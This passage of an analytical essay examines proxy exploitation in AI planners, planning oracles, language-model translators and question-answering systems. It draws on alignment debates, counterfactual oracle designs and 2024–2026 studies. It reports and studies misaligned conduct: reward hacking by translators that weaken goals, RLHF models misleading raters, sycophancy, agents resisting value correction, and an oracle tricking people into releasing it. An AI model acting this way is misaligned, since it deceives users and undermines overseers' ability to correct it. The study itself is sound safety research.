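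A defender of this view applied it to Liemonds, the fake diamonds. An agent that wants diamonds will study geology, visit jewellers and read about how diamonds form. This research leads it towards diamonds rather than Liemonds, which require a different process. The agent might well accept a Liemond if handed one, but it has no reason to look for a way to make them.

The same commenter compared two ways of finding a picture that a flawed face recogniser will rate highly. A search over all possible pictures will probably find meaningless patterns that happen to trigger the recogniser. But if a program that generates realistic faces produces 10,000 pictures and the recogniser picks the five it rates highest, the commenter was willing to bet that all five would be faces.

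How safe this is depends on how rare exploits are and how many plans the agent compares. Suppose one in a million of the plans an agent normally thinks of exploits its evaluator, and that such a plan always gets the highest score. The agent then has about a 1% chance of choosing an exploit if it compares 10,000 plans, and is almost certain to choose one if it compares ten million. Good planning habits therefore protect an agent that considers a few plans much better than one that considers millions.

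The two sides of the debate did agree that the tree-search agent optimises its value function. They also agreed about an agent that picks a possible future h with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), where U is its score and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose there are a thousand sound futures that score 10 and one exploit that scores 15. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent picks the exploit 96% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it picks the exploit only 13% of the time, but it is also less likely to prefer an excellent plan to a good one. Such an agent needs a scoring rule with no large errors in the agent's favour, whether it plans internally or not.

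### What the agent would mind

An agent can plan using a world model M, which predicts a plan's outcome, and an evaluator U, which scores that outcome. A grader-optimizer wants the plan a with the largest U(M(a)), and it is done once it finds that plan. An agent that cares about real outcomes treats U(M(a)) as an estimate of how much it will like the result. If M is wrong, the agent will be disappointed by its own standards, so it has a reason to check its predictions, collect more information or stop searching early.

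Errors in U are different because, if the agent's values really do count Liemonds as diamonds, a factory full of Liemonds won't disappoint the agent, and reflection gives it no reason to avoid building one. Turner's argument therefore works best for wrong predictions and for plans that appeal to one part of the agent's values but badly violate the rest. It is much weaker for values that are about the wrong thing.

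An agent has to be able to notice when its predictions are wrong. In the Wall experiment, the planner's own predictions gave almost no sign of which plans would fail. An agent that cared about getting through the door would have needed another source of information, such as the extra check the researchers added.

A commenter called tailcalled made a similar point about the value-child. The boy might read a popular book on neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would help him concentrate, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an upward error in the child's evaluation. He answered that the value-child isn't looking for such errors, while the evaluation-child is. That seems right, and it probably makes such errors less common, but they can still be fatal.

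### New situations and bad ideas

Critics in the robustness debate argued that an agent will run into exploits in new situations even if it doesn't look for them. It may learn in training to avoid the tricks that are possible there, but others become possible after deployment, and a creative planner is likely to think of some of them. One critic gave the example of a person who values saving lives and considers freezing people's heads so that a computer can simulate their minds later. This is a bizarre loophole in terms of genetic fitness, since a simulated person has no genes. Nothing in our evolutionary past rewarded the idea, but people reached it by ordinary reasoning about what they valued.

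Training might even preserve a habit of looking for loopholes. The same critic imagined an agent that finds a flaw in its value function every 100 training steps, and trainers who take 50 steps to correct each one. Until each correction, the habit of trying odd tricks earns rewards. The correction then fixes the value function but doesn't discourage the habit. The defender replied that habits that produce real diamonds earn rewards all the time, so they should gradually replace the others. Which effect is stronger depends on details of training that neither could specify, but it could be tested.

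The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people already plan in the reflective way Turner recommends, and still invent cults and disastrous ideologies. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, and might come across dangerous ideas about as often. One reply was that many of these ideas spread because other people worked to make them persuasive, so they show what happens when there is an outside adversary. But Dai thought many came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner conceded that people sometimes fall for such ideas, and added that one part of a mind can mislead another, as when someone who wants a golden laptop persuades himself that buying it would help the economy.

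I find Dai's objection stronger than the replies to it. It shows that the search can reach the evaluator's errors without aiming at them, which is all the third assumption requires. It doesn't show that a reflective agent is as badly off as a grader-optimizer, because people with strange ideas usually weren't looking for the idea that would fool them most thoroughly.

### Giving up the search for the best plan

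Another objection is that planning is too useful to give up, because a developer whose agent looks for the best plan may win any fair competition against one whose agent doesn't. Turner rejects this premise. He argues that an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort defending its evaluator against plans it needn't have considered, and would do better to exclude large parts of the search. The Wall experiment is consistent with this argument, but longer searches didn't always do harm in that study, so a developer can't assume that a narrower search is also more effective.

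Critics also questioned whether the distinction between the two children would hold in a real program. Someone on Turner's side of the debate sketched how an agent with direct values might work. The sketch looked to one critic like an ordinary planner that predicts consequences and picks the plan it prefers. He had expected Turner to count such a planner as a grader-optimizer. He asked for a definition that would exclude the sketch, include the systems developers were likely to build, and still imply that a grader-optimizer would probably be disastrous.

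I think a workable test is what the agent does when it learns that a high score was a mistake. A man who wants a fun day with his brother picks another plan if he learns that the fairground is closed, while a man who only wants a high fun rating doesn't care as long as the rating stays high. It may be impossible to tell the two apart from a short sketch of a program, because both score plans and take the best.

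A grader-optimizer, which aims only at a high score from its grader, also wouldn't necessarily change its aim if it reflected more. Turner describes a man called Bill whose only wish is to believe that he owns diamonds, and who studies psychology to get better at deceiving himself. A critic replied that this goal is coherent. Bill might worry that brain surgery would turn him into somebody else, but he has no reason to look for real diamonds. A defender of Turner's view conceded that such an agent needn't regard its grader as mistaken.

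### Where the value-child gets his values

The mother in the story chooses which child she will have, but a real designer has to produce the value-child by training. The same critic asked why the result wouldn't be an "almost-value-child", who values doing difficult things, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. In the diamond case, the trainers might mistakenly reward the agent for producing pictures of diamonds, or the agent might learn to value transparent rocks in general and fill the universe with quartz.

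Defenders of direct values replied that a grader-optimizer has this problem too, since its designers have to make the agent care about the grader's output. The designers also need a grader that the agent can't fool, whereas with the value-child they only have to get the values right. The critic was not persuaded that two small errors must be worse than one large one. He added that with a separate evaluator, the designers don't have to settle everything in advance. If they are unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the evaluator can give the highest score to a plan for finding out, and they can change the evaluator later without retraining the agent.

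The evaluator's errors can also enter through training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines methods that use one AI system, the helper, to align another, the main system. It rates the risk that the main system will exploit the helper as high for many of these methods and present for all of them, though it describes the ratings as subjective. The paper treats flaws in an already aligned main system as much less of a concern, because they would not necessarily make it dangerous. This supports Turner's claim that sound values needn't be perfectly robust, but the paper also suggests that designers may need a fairly robust evaluator to instil those values.

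Turner and Baker say only that a superintelligent value-child would not have this problem. They think something else may well go wrong with it.

### A planner with nothing but a score

The kind of planning oracle Karnofsky sketched is a grader-optimizer by design. It may have no desires, but it selects plans exactly as the evaluation-child does.

The reflective agent protects itself by choosing how to search, dropping lines of thought that look wrong, and rejecting results that conflict with its other values. When the planner is a separate module, the user must do most of this. One defender of Turner's view said that a sensible planner would avoid paying someone to produce the most convincing-looking plan possible. Asking a planning oracle for the plan with the highest score is very similar to paying for such a plan.

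The same commenter thought that a reflective agent might well contain a general-purpose planning routine, which it would use for particular tasks such as finding a route to a bar. The agent would ignore the answer if it was too strange or too extreme. A planning oracle can work like that routine, with the user in place of the rest of the agent. The user can make small requests and reject odd suggestions. But the agent can intervene during the search, while the user usually sees only the final plan.

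In the hospital, an agent that wants patients to see a doctor sooner might consider registering them later, but it would reject the idea because they would wait just as long. A planning oracle whose evaluator relies on the register ranks the idea first, and the manager may see no sign of why it scored so well. Compared with using an agent with sound values, using a separate planner can therefore increase exposure to proxy exploitation.

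A detached module doesn't have to search exhaustively, though. A designer can have it draw a few plans from the kinds that people usually make and return the best of those. In another forum discussion, a commenter imagined a chess player who asks an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle tells him to ask about the grandmaster's trip to Madrid and then come back for another plan. The grandmaster, who had an affair in Madrid, understands the threat and tries to lose gracefully. Another participant replied that a system can do the task very well without being nearly so thorough. If the player is content with a strong opening and some advice about the grandmaster's weaknesses, the oracle doesn't need to search for a plan that covers every possible mishap.

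The comparison also changes if the agent's values are unsound. Suppose training has left the hospital's agent caring about the recorded wait. It can reflect on its planning and still choose late registration, because that plan gives it what it wants. It may also try to keep its values as they are. Turner and Baker expect the value-child to guard his love of hard work against change, since a future self who cared less would work less. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares about the recorded wait has a reason to stop the hospital from correcting its values. With a planning oracle, the hospital can replace the evaluator before the next request if somebody has noticed what is wrong with it.

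## What a separate planner makes of a request

A hospital manager who asks a planning oracle to halve waiting times knows much more about what she wants than she puts into the request. She wants every patient to see a doctor and the night staff to get their breaks, and she would rather keep the four-hour wait than have somebody die in the car park. The planner gets only her one-sentence request, which the system converts into an evaluator. Anything the request leaves out or the conversion loses has no influence on the search.

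An agent that plans for itself and cares about the patients can judge plans by more than the request. Suppose its search reaches a plan that sends people with minor injuries to a clinic across town, an option the request doesn't mention. The agent can consider whether those people would be better off, keep or drop the plan accordingly, and do the same at the next branch. A separate planner can only score the plan with an evaluator derived from the request. Separating the planner therefore adds a point of failure, because whoever holds the aim has to convey it to the module that searches.

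In 2007, Yudkowsky described an extreme case called the Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs. In his example, the user wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine can't take instructions in English, so he specifies a large distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. This meets the specification, which mentioned only where she should be, and it requires no malice or error of physics. The user could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be unhurt, but Yudkowsky argued that each addition still leaves out other things he cares about. The pump also brings about whatever outcome it finds, whereas a planning oracle gives its user a chance to object.

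An agent that works for somebody gets its aim as a request, just as a separate planner does. A manager types the same sentence whether the system will act on it or only return a plan. If neither system knows anything beyond that sentence, both will misread it in the same way, so separating planning from action makes no difference.

The extra step matters when whoever passes on the request understands the aim better than the request conveys it. This can happen when an agent with sound values hands its planning to a separate module. The manager has to explain the aim to the agent, and the agent then has to explain it again to the planner. If each step preserved what mattered 95% of the time, and mistakes were independent and never cancelled out, what mattered would reach the planner about 90% of the time.

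The step also matters when planning raises a question nobody foresaw, such as the one about the clinic across town. An agent can settle the question from what it knows about the manager, or ask her, but a planner that has already converted the request into a score can do neither. All of this assumes the agent's own values are sound.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

*Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* reproduces in full Karnofsky's sketch of a "Google Maps AGI". The sketch's first line constructs a utility function from the user's input, and this function serves as the evaluator. Karnofsky assumed that this step would capture a speaker's meaning about as well as a person does.

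The next lines loop through every possible action, score each one, and keep the best. If the list really contains every possible action, turning patients away is one of them. The last line reports the highest-scoring action. For this step, Karnofsky imagined an interface that splits the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

The program reads the request once, before the loop starts, and turns it into a utility function that gives each outcome a number. It has no step for consulting the user when a promising action raises a new question. If the request has two plausible meanings, the program has to use one of them, or some mixture, and it doesn't notify the user. A designer could build a model of the user into the utility function, so that each outcome gets the score the user would give it. The search would then aim for high scores from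 the model, which is grader-optimization.

Yudkowsky counted four unexplained components in the sketch: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without checking all of them, and one that explains the result. He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet specified them. An agent needs the first three too. He concluded that building a safe planning oracle would take much the same skills as building a safe agent, and that phrases like "just make suggestions" hide the difficulty because they are in English rather than mathematics.

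### The cheapest way to get rid of a disease

Plans can be hard to explain. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning oracle proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted. A designer who no longer wants to trust such answers without understanding them might change the utility function so that plans score well only if the user can understand them.

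Yudkowsky illustrated what might happen next with an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The oracle answers that he can't get rid of it, that he will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself. His death eliminates the disease at no cost and fulfills the prediction that he would die soon.

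The example concerns a utility function that rewards accurate explanations. Yudkowsky thought other utility functions would fail differently. If the function rewards only a good final outcome, the oracle may tell the user something false because believing it leads him to the right action. If it rewards the user's happiness, the search favours answers that persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

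None of them follows directly from Karnofsky's program, though. The program compares actions before it writes its report, so nothing in the code selects wording for its effect on the reader. To produce the answer to the patient, a program would have to search over possible messages and score each one by what he does after reading it. One forum participant made this argument and thought designers would have to program such behaviour specially. Another complained that Yudkowsky's reply concerned only planners capable of original research, while Google Maps already gives useful plans without any of these problems.

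Yudkowsky's point is stronger for plans that people can't understand. Displaying the winning action is enough for a bus route or a staff rota, but for a plan with ten thousand steps, some part of the system needs a rule for choosing which twenty to mention.

### A good summary needs a definition

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong centred his own objection to Karnofsky on this rule. He imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering. In the optimistic version, the tool lists two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and people choose the second. Armstrong expected a much longer list that began with many ways of killing or lobotomising people and perhaps contained no acceptable plan. He still thought the list would be worth having, because users could see that the tool had misunderstood them, adjust it and try again.

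That only works if the users understand the plan. An efficient plan that would kill all humans would list steps like funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and sending a certain email to a politician, without stating the result. The users depend on the tool's summary to learn what these steps lead to, and a designer has to specify what makes a summary good.

If the criterion for a good summary is that people in the future would agree it was good, a plan that lobotomises everyone, summarised as "cure all humans", could score very well, depending on how the designer defines agreement. An objective definition of a good summary has the Outcome Pump's problem, because it may omit something that matters, such as human autonomy. Armstrong concluded that the criterion for summaries plays the role that the utility function plays in an agent, and a wrong criterion can have equally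 bad results.

The designers also can't easily use the tool to find a better criterion. They could ask it for several summaries of a plan and pick the best, but without understanding the plan they can't tell which summary is accurate. They could train it on small problems whose answers they know, but that would not guarantee good summaries of very large ones. Armstrong thought spot checks would help a little, and he judged the tool slightly safer than an unrestricted agent.

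One of Karnofsky's readers defended him by saying that he had probably meant systems that are less powerful and easier to inspect, with knowledge in a form that people can read and correct. Another said that a tool only has to report correctly which plans would lead to a high value of some quantity, and isn't trying to bring that value about.

The second defence is a reply to the charge that a tool will set out to deceive its users. We still need to define a correct report, because two summaries can both be true and leave very different impressions. For example, "Registration moves to a later stage of the intake process" is a true description of the plan to register patients two hours late. How much this matters depends mainly on the size of the plan, and most of the plans Karnofsky had in mind were small enough to read.

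### What language models fill in

In 2012, the first line of Karnofsky's program seemed the hardest to write, but language models now do something close to what it required. They have learned what people usually mean from huge amounts of human text, and a current model given the manager's request would very probably infer that she doesn't want to turn patients away. The crudest literal misinterpretations, like the one that killed the mother in the burning building, are therefore much less likely than people assumed in the early debate.

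However, a model can't infer facts about what a user wants that are neither in the request nor common knowledge, such as a hospital's rule that only senior nurses may open the patient database. The system then has to detect that information is missing and either find it or ask the user.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with such gaps, using seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions. One version had full instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary of the file. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that supplies a model with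 context and manages its use of tools.

With unclear goals, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. This partly reflects good behaviour, because some agents stopped to ask a question and the experiment provided no answers. With unclear constraints, the completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points.

That last number is good evidence that agents don't reliably guess a rule missing from their instructions, but weak evidence that they are careless. Half of the versions with unclear constraints left out the relevant restrictions, yet the scoring still enforced them. The environments also contained tools that reached protected information or acted outside the constraints, so an agent could fail by breaking a rule that nobody had told it. A planner that sees only the request would have the same problem.

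Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. Wherever an agent had asked something, they replaced its result with the average result for the same model and harness under full instructions. This substitution mainly recovered unfinished work, and most constraint violations remained. Since the agents usually obeyed the constraints they knew about, they probably seldom asked in the runs where they broke one. An agent can tell when it has no goal but may not notice that a rule is missing. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, so the surrounding software seems to strongly influence whether a system checks what its user wants.

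*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that maintain software systems. When instructions are harmless but incomplete, agents from several developers sometimes act on the wrong target or do more than the user intended. A test that counts only completed tasks misses these errors.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given an ambiguous question often settle on one reading and answer confidently. Prompts that encouraged clarification didn't solve the problem, because the models then either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests that this is because developers mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge when they need more information.

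Li and colleagues propose training both skills together, with a separate reward for each. The model receives the first reward for asking when the query is ambiguous and answering when it isn't. The second reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second model, kept fixed during training, assigns to the correct answer. A vague question gets little of this reward because the reply to it adds little information. The method needs training examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and an agent's real work doesn't come with such labels.

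Experiments can also let the agent get answers to its questions. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for asking the user questions. The tool has access to the original instructions, so the experimenters can measure how much performance each question restores. They can also vary how much of a burden on the user each question seems to the agent.

These experiments give some support to the objection that an agent also depends on its request. The agents could plan for themselves and still violated constraints they didn't know about. Their freedom to look around also had limited value. When context was ambiguous or missing in *AM-Bench*, they used on average about 67,000 more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per run than with full instructions, possibly because they were comparing data sources, but this didn't improve their success rate. However,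 an agent can stop halfway to ask a question. A separate planner can do so only if its designer provides a way to send a question back.

### When the planner gets a formal problem

*Classical planners* are a kind of separate planner that has been in use for decades. They take a problem written in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and search for a sequence of actions that solves it. In PDDL, a domain file lists the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end.

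Few people can write PDDL, so researchers have language models translate ordinary requests into it. The language model serves as the first line of Karnofsky's program, and the classical planner does the search. This helps researchers study requests because a separate program can check that the plan solves the formal problem. If a plan passes that check and still isn't what the user wanted, the error is in the translation, the domain file or the request.

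Suppose three blocks stand on a table, and the user wants A on B and B on C. The correct plan has four steps: pick up B, put it on C, pick up A, and put it on B. If the translation omits "B on C", the planner returns a valid two-step plan that only puts A on B and looks more efficient than the correct one.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this type of error occurs. Its dataset contains 145,918 generated pairs of descriptions and correct formal problems from three simple domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. To compare a model's translation with the correct one, a program turns both into graphs of objects and facts, adds goal facts that the problem implies but doesn't state, and checks whether the graphs match, ignoring object names.

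Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% were correct, so about three quarters of the solvable ones were not what the user had requested. Many of the errors were technical. GPT-4o often declared types for its objects because other versions of the same domains use them, although the domain file in its instructions had none. A checker that ignored these declarations would have counted far more problems as correct. The error rate therefore greatly overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood what the user wanted.

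Newer models do much better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models up to three attempts at each problem. A parser, a planner, a plan checker and a second language model acting as critic checked each attempt and either accepted it or returned comments. The researchers then compared the final version with a reference. They tested about 60 problems from *Planetarium* and another 60 that involve durations or quantities, such as fuel, and are written in PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language.

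| Study | Problems | Translator | Solvable or accepted | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | *Planetarium* | GPT-4o | 94% | 25% |
| Rosa and colleagues | *Planetarium* | GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% |
| Rosa and colleagues | *Planetarium* | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Rosa and colleagues | *Planetarium* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Rosa and colleagues | PDDL 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | 7% (stricter test) |
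| Rosa and colleagues | PDDL 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | 25% (stricter test) |

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still quotes results of 24.8% to 34.2% on *Planetarium*, but these newer models score far higher. In simple domains with complete descriptions, when a language model writes a solvable problem, it is now nearly always the one requested.

The low scores on PDDL 2.1 are harder to interpret. No program was available to decide whether two such problems are equivalent, so the researchers checked whether they had the same structure after renaming objects. This test also rejects correct translations that express the same problem differently. On *Planetarium*, it rejected 23% of Claude Opus 4.7's problems even though all of them were equivalent to the reference. The true rate for PDDL 2.1 is probably well above 7% or 25%, but nobody has measured it. The faults Rosa and colleagues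 list include missing starting quantities and a missing or wrong statement of what the planner should minimise. If that statement is missing, the planner may return a plan that doesn't minimise what the user asked it to.

Automatic checks didn't reliably find unfaithful translations. The researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the critic on 13. In the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1-mini as both translator and critic, repairs sometimes made the translation worse. On one set of delivery and satellite problems, repairs raised the acceptance rate from 40% to 42%, while the share of problems that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%.

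Most of these descriptions were also tidier than ordinary requests. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used 90 goals written by employees of their planning company. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of them. The models had to translate only the goal, and six models from 2025 translated between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly.

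Half of those goals were impossible to express in the given domain, and the right response was to say so. Each model instead produced a formal goal for two to four of these 45 requests. The planner then gets a problem that looks normal but doesn't match what the user asked for. An early version of the instructions led to many more such errors. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express, which suggests that models are more likely to decline when the instructions describe that option clearly.

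### Training a translator to please the solver

Checking translations by hand takes a lot of work, so developers may instead train the translator on whether the planner finds a solution. Because the translator writes the problem that the planner solves, it can then succeed by writing an easier problem than the one requested.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, tested this with a small language model that wrote both the domain file and the problem file. Without special training, and with up to six calls to the solver, it produced solvable files for 35% of tasks, but 22% of those files departed from the request. After training on solver success alone, it produced solvable files for 40% of tasks, but 36% of those departed from the request. The share of tasks with a translation that was both solvable and faithful didn't improve, going from 27% to 26%.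 The most common fault was a weakened goal, such as specifying A on B but omitting C.

This is proxy exploitation in the translation step. The planner worked properly and solved the problems it received, but we can't infer from its success whether anyone had asked for those problems to be solved.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that trains the same model to also predict whether the solver will succeed and to repair failed translations. They report that 71% of the resulting translations were solvable and that only 6% of those departed from the request. They attribute this to the three tasks sharing most of the model's parameters, which leaves less room for shortcuts that help with only one task. The result needs confirmation, because nothing in the training rewards faithfulness directly. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. On block problems with disguised names, it reports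 13% faithful success for the system without the predictor in one place, and no success at all for what appears to be the same system in another.

### Details that never reach the planner

A correct translation can still leave the planner without facts that matter. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a classical planner arranges a trip and language-model agents make the bookings. The planner might know only the traveller's location, destination, means of transport and places to visit. The agent that books a flight may also know the total budget and the hotel's check-in time. That agent can therefore make a booking that succeeds but conflicts with the rest of the plan, for example because the times don't fit.

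Their system checks for such conflicts after each booking. When it finds one, a language model updates the formal problem and the planner starts again. Daneshi and colleagues also suggest that booking agents could propose additions to the planner's model when it seems to lack something important. Both methods send information back to the planner after it has produced a plan, which the one-way program in Karnofsky's sketch doesn't allow. Both work best when a wrong booking is easy to cancel.

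One clear advantage of a formal problem over an agent's private understanding of its task is that it puts the interpretation in writing before the search begins. The goals in the simpler problems of Rosa and colleagues contained about five facts on average, few enough for a person to check. Most users can't read PDDL, so the researchers propose that future systems explain the formal problem to the user and revise it in conversation. The explanation has to include the right details, as Armstrong warned, but five facts are much easier to summarise than a plan with thousands of steps. If the hospital manager read that the planner would minimise the average *recorded* wait, she might well notice that the word "recorded" had been added.

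## How question-answering systems come to exploit a proxy

A hospital manager who distrusts planning oracles can instead ask a predictor about her own proposals, such as adding a second assessment desk. The predictor doesn't search through thousands of plans, so there is no search that could find errors in its scoring.

Training a predictor is also a search, because the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system in whatever direction raises its score. The robot arm learned to flip its Lego block this way, without planning. A question-answering system can similarly learn to exploit its score because of how people respond to its answers. They may reward answers for being convincing, or act on an answer and so change the outcome that determines its score.

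### Answers that convince

Developers usually train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a reward model predicts people would rate highly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list two of its assumptions: that raters recognise good performance, and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. The first assumption is doubtful whenever an answer is hard to check.

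Suppose a system answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. It can raise this to 75% by answering 70% of the questions correctly. It can also reach 75% without becoming more accurate, if raters come to approve 60% of its wrong answers. Both changes earn the same reward, so training favours whichever is easier to learn, and on hard questions that is often making wrong answers more convincing.

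*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by having language models answer questions about long passages and write programs, two tasks with a known standard of correctness. The researchers trained the models in the ordinary way and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

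The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which a model received only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passage questions, the reward depended only on the final answer, so the training did not improve the explanations. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure".

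This comparison suggests that the misleading answers came from the approval reward and not from reinforcement learning as such. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by approval alone could miss the problem, and might well prefer the one that produced misleading answers.

The size of the effect is less certain. Evaluators given an hour instead of a few minutes would probably have caught more mistakes, and the models date from 2024. A perfect reward requires known answers, and developers rely on approval largely because they don't have those answers.

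A related habit is *sycophancy*, in which a system tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

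In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared how chatbots and people responded to the same personal dilemmas. The chatbots endorsed the user's behaviour about 50% more often. In experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic system became more certain they were right and less willing to reconcile with the other person, but they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A system trained on such ratings would learn to keep giving sycophantic answers, even though these harmed its users.

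The hospital's predictor could go wrong in the same way. If the manager rates each forecast the day she receives it, she will probably prefer forecasts that favour her own proposals, and training on her ratings will produce more of them. She could avoid this by scoring each forecast a month later against patients' actual waiting times. That would remove the reward for flattery, but it would open the other route to exploiting the proxy.

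### Answers that change the outcome

A forecast that people read can change the outcome it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt because of the prediction.

Suppose the company has a 30% chance of failing if the system predicts survival, and a 90% chance if it predicts failure. A prediction of survival is then right 70% of the time and a prediction of failure 90% of the time. A system rewarded for accuracy does better by predicting failure, even though nobody wanted the company to fail and it would probably have survived if the system had predicted survival.

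The system can learn to do this without working it out. If its training includes the outcomes of predictions that people read, gloomy predictions about fragile companies will earn more reward than hopeful ones, and the system will make more of them. A system trained only on old records can't learn the habit this way, because its predictions can't affect events that have already happened.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with a *causal influence diagram*, a set of boxes joined by arrows that show what affects what. The diagram for an answering system has boxes for the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The question affects the answer, and the answer affects the world because people read it. The question, the answer and the world together determine the reward, because it depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct.

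They say that a system has an *intervention incentive* on a part of the diagram if controlling that part would let it earn a higher expected reward than it could otherwise get. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows still leads from that part to the reward after one removes any arrows that carry useless information to the decision. In the answering system's diagram, an arrow leads directly from the world to the reward, so the system can have an incentive to influence the world.

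It can do so only if there is also an arrow from the answer to the world. People might like gravity to be weaker, for example, but no decision they make can change it. An answering system is dangerous in this respect only if it has both the incentive and the ability, so a designer can remove the problem by removing either arrow.

If the chain of arrows exists, the theorem implies only that some set of probabilities gives the system an incentive, and the actual probabilities may not. The incentive is also defined by the best possible policy, which a trained system may never find. The theorem is more reassuring when the chain is missing, because then no choice of probabilities creates the incentive, provided that the diagram is accurate.

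### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

People must read a system's answers for them to be useful, and something must score answers for the system to learn to get them right, but the two need not happen on the same occasion. The *counterfactual oracle*, which *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes in detail, removes one arrow on some occasions and the other arrow on the rest.

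After the system answers a question, a random draw decides whether people will read the answer. Usually they do, but only after the system has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally no person ever sees the answer, and an automated process sets the reward by comparing the answer with the real outcome once it is known.

| What happens to the answer | Can it change the world? | Does the reward depend on the world? |
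|---|---|---|
| People read it and it earns a score | Yes | Yes |
| People read it and the reward is zero | Yes | No |
| It stays hidden and earns a score | No | Yes |

The first row is the ordinary arrangement, and the counterfactual oracle alternates between the other two. The system must be unable to predict which one applies. If it could predict that people would read an answer, it would have no incentive to make that answer good. Because it can't, its best policy is to answer every question as if the answer will stay hidden.

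The reward also has to favour honest estimates. Let F be the true outcome and o the system's answer, and let I be 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

R = −I × (F − o)².

This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the system does best on average by reporting the expected value of F. If a wait will be three or five hours with equal probability, an answer of four always loses 1 point, while an answer of three loses 0 or 4 points, an average of 2. Because of the factor I, the system reports the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

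Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle for an extreme case. They assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence that would earn the largest possible reward by escaping, and that could give at least one answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. An ordinary oracle would give that answer, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing from doing so, because it has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads the answer. The design works only if the oracle has no goals that extend past its own question and can't corrupt the automated scoring.

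The drawback is that the system learns only from the few answers that stay hidden. If each answer has a 1% chance of staying hidden, 1,000 questions produce about 10 scored answers. A batch of 100 questions has a 37% chance of producing none, and a system that needed 5,000 scored answers would need about 500,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves fewer for people to use. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest putting several questions into one session, so that a single random draw decides whether all the answers are hidden and scored.

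People also have to do without the hidden answers. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

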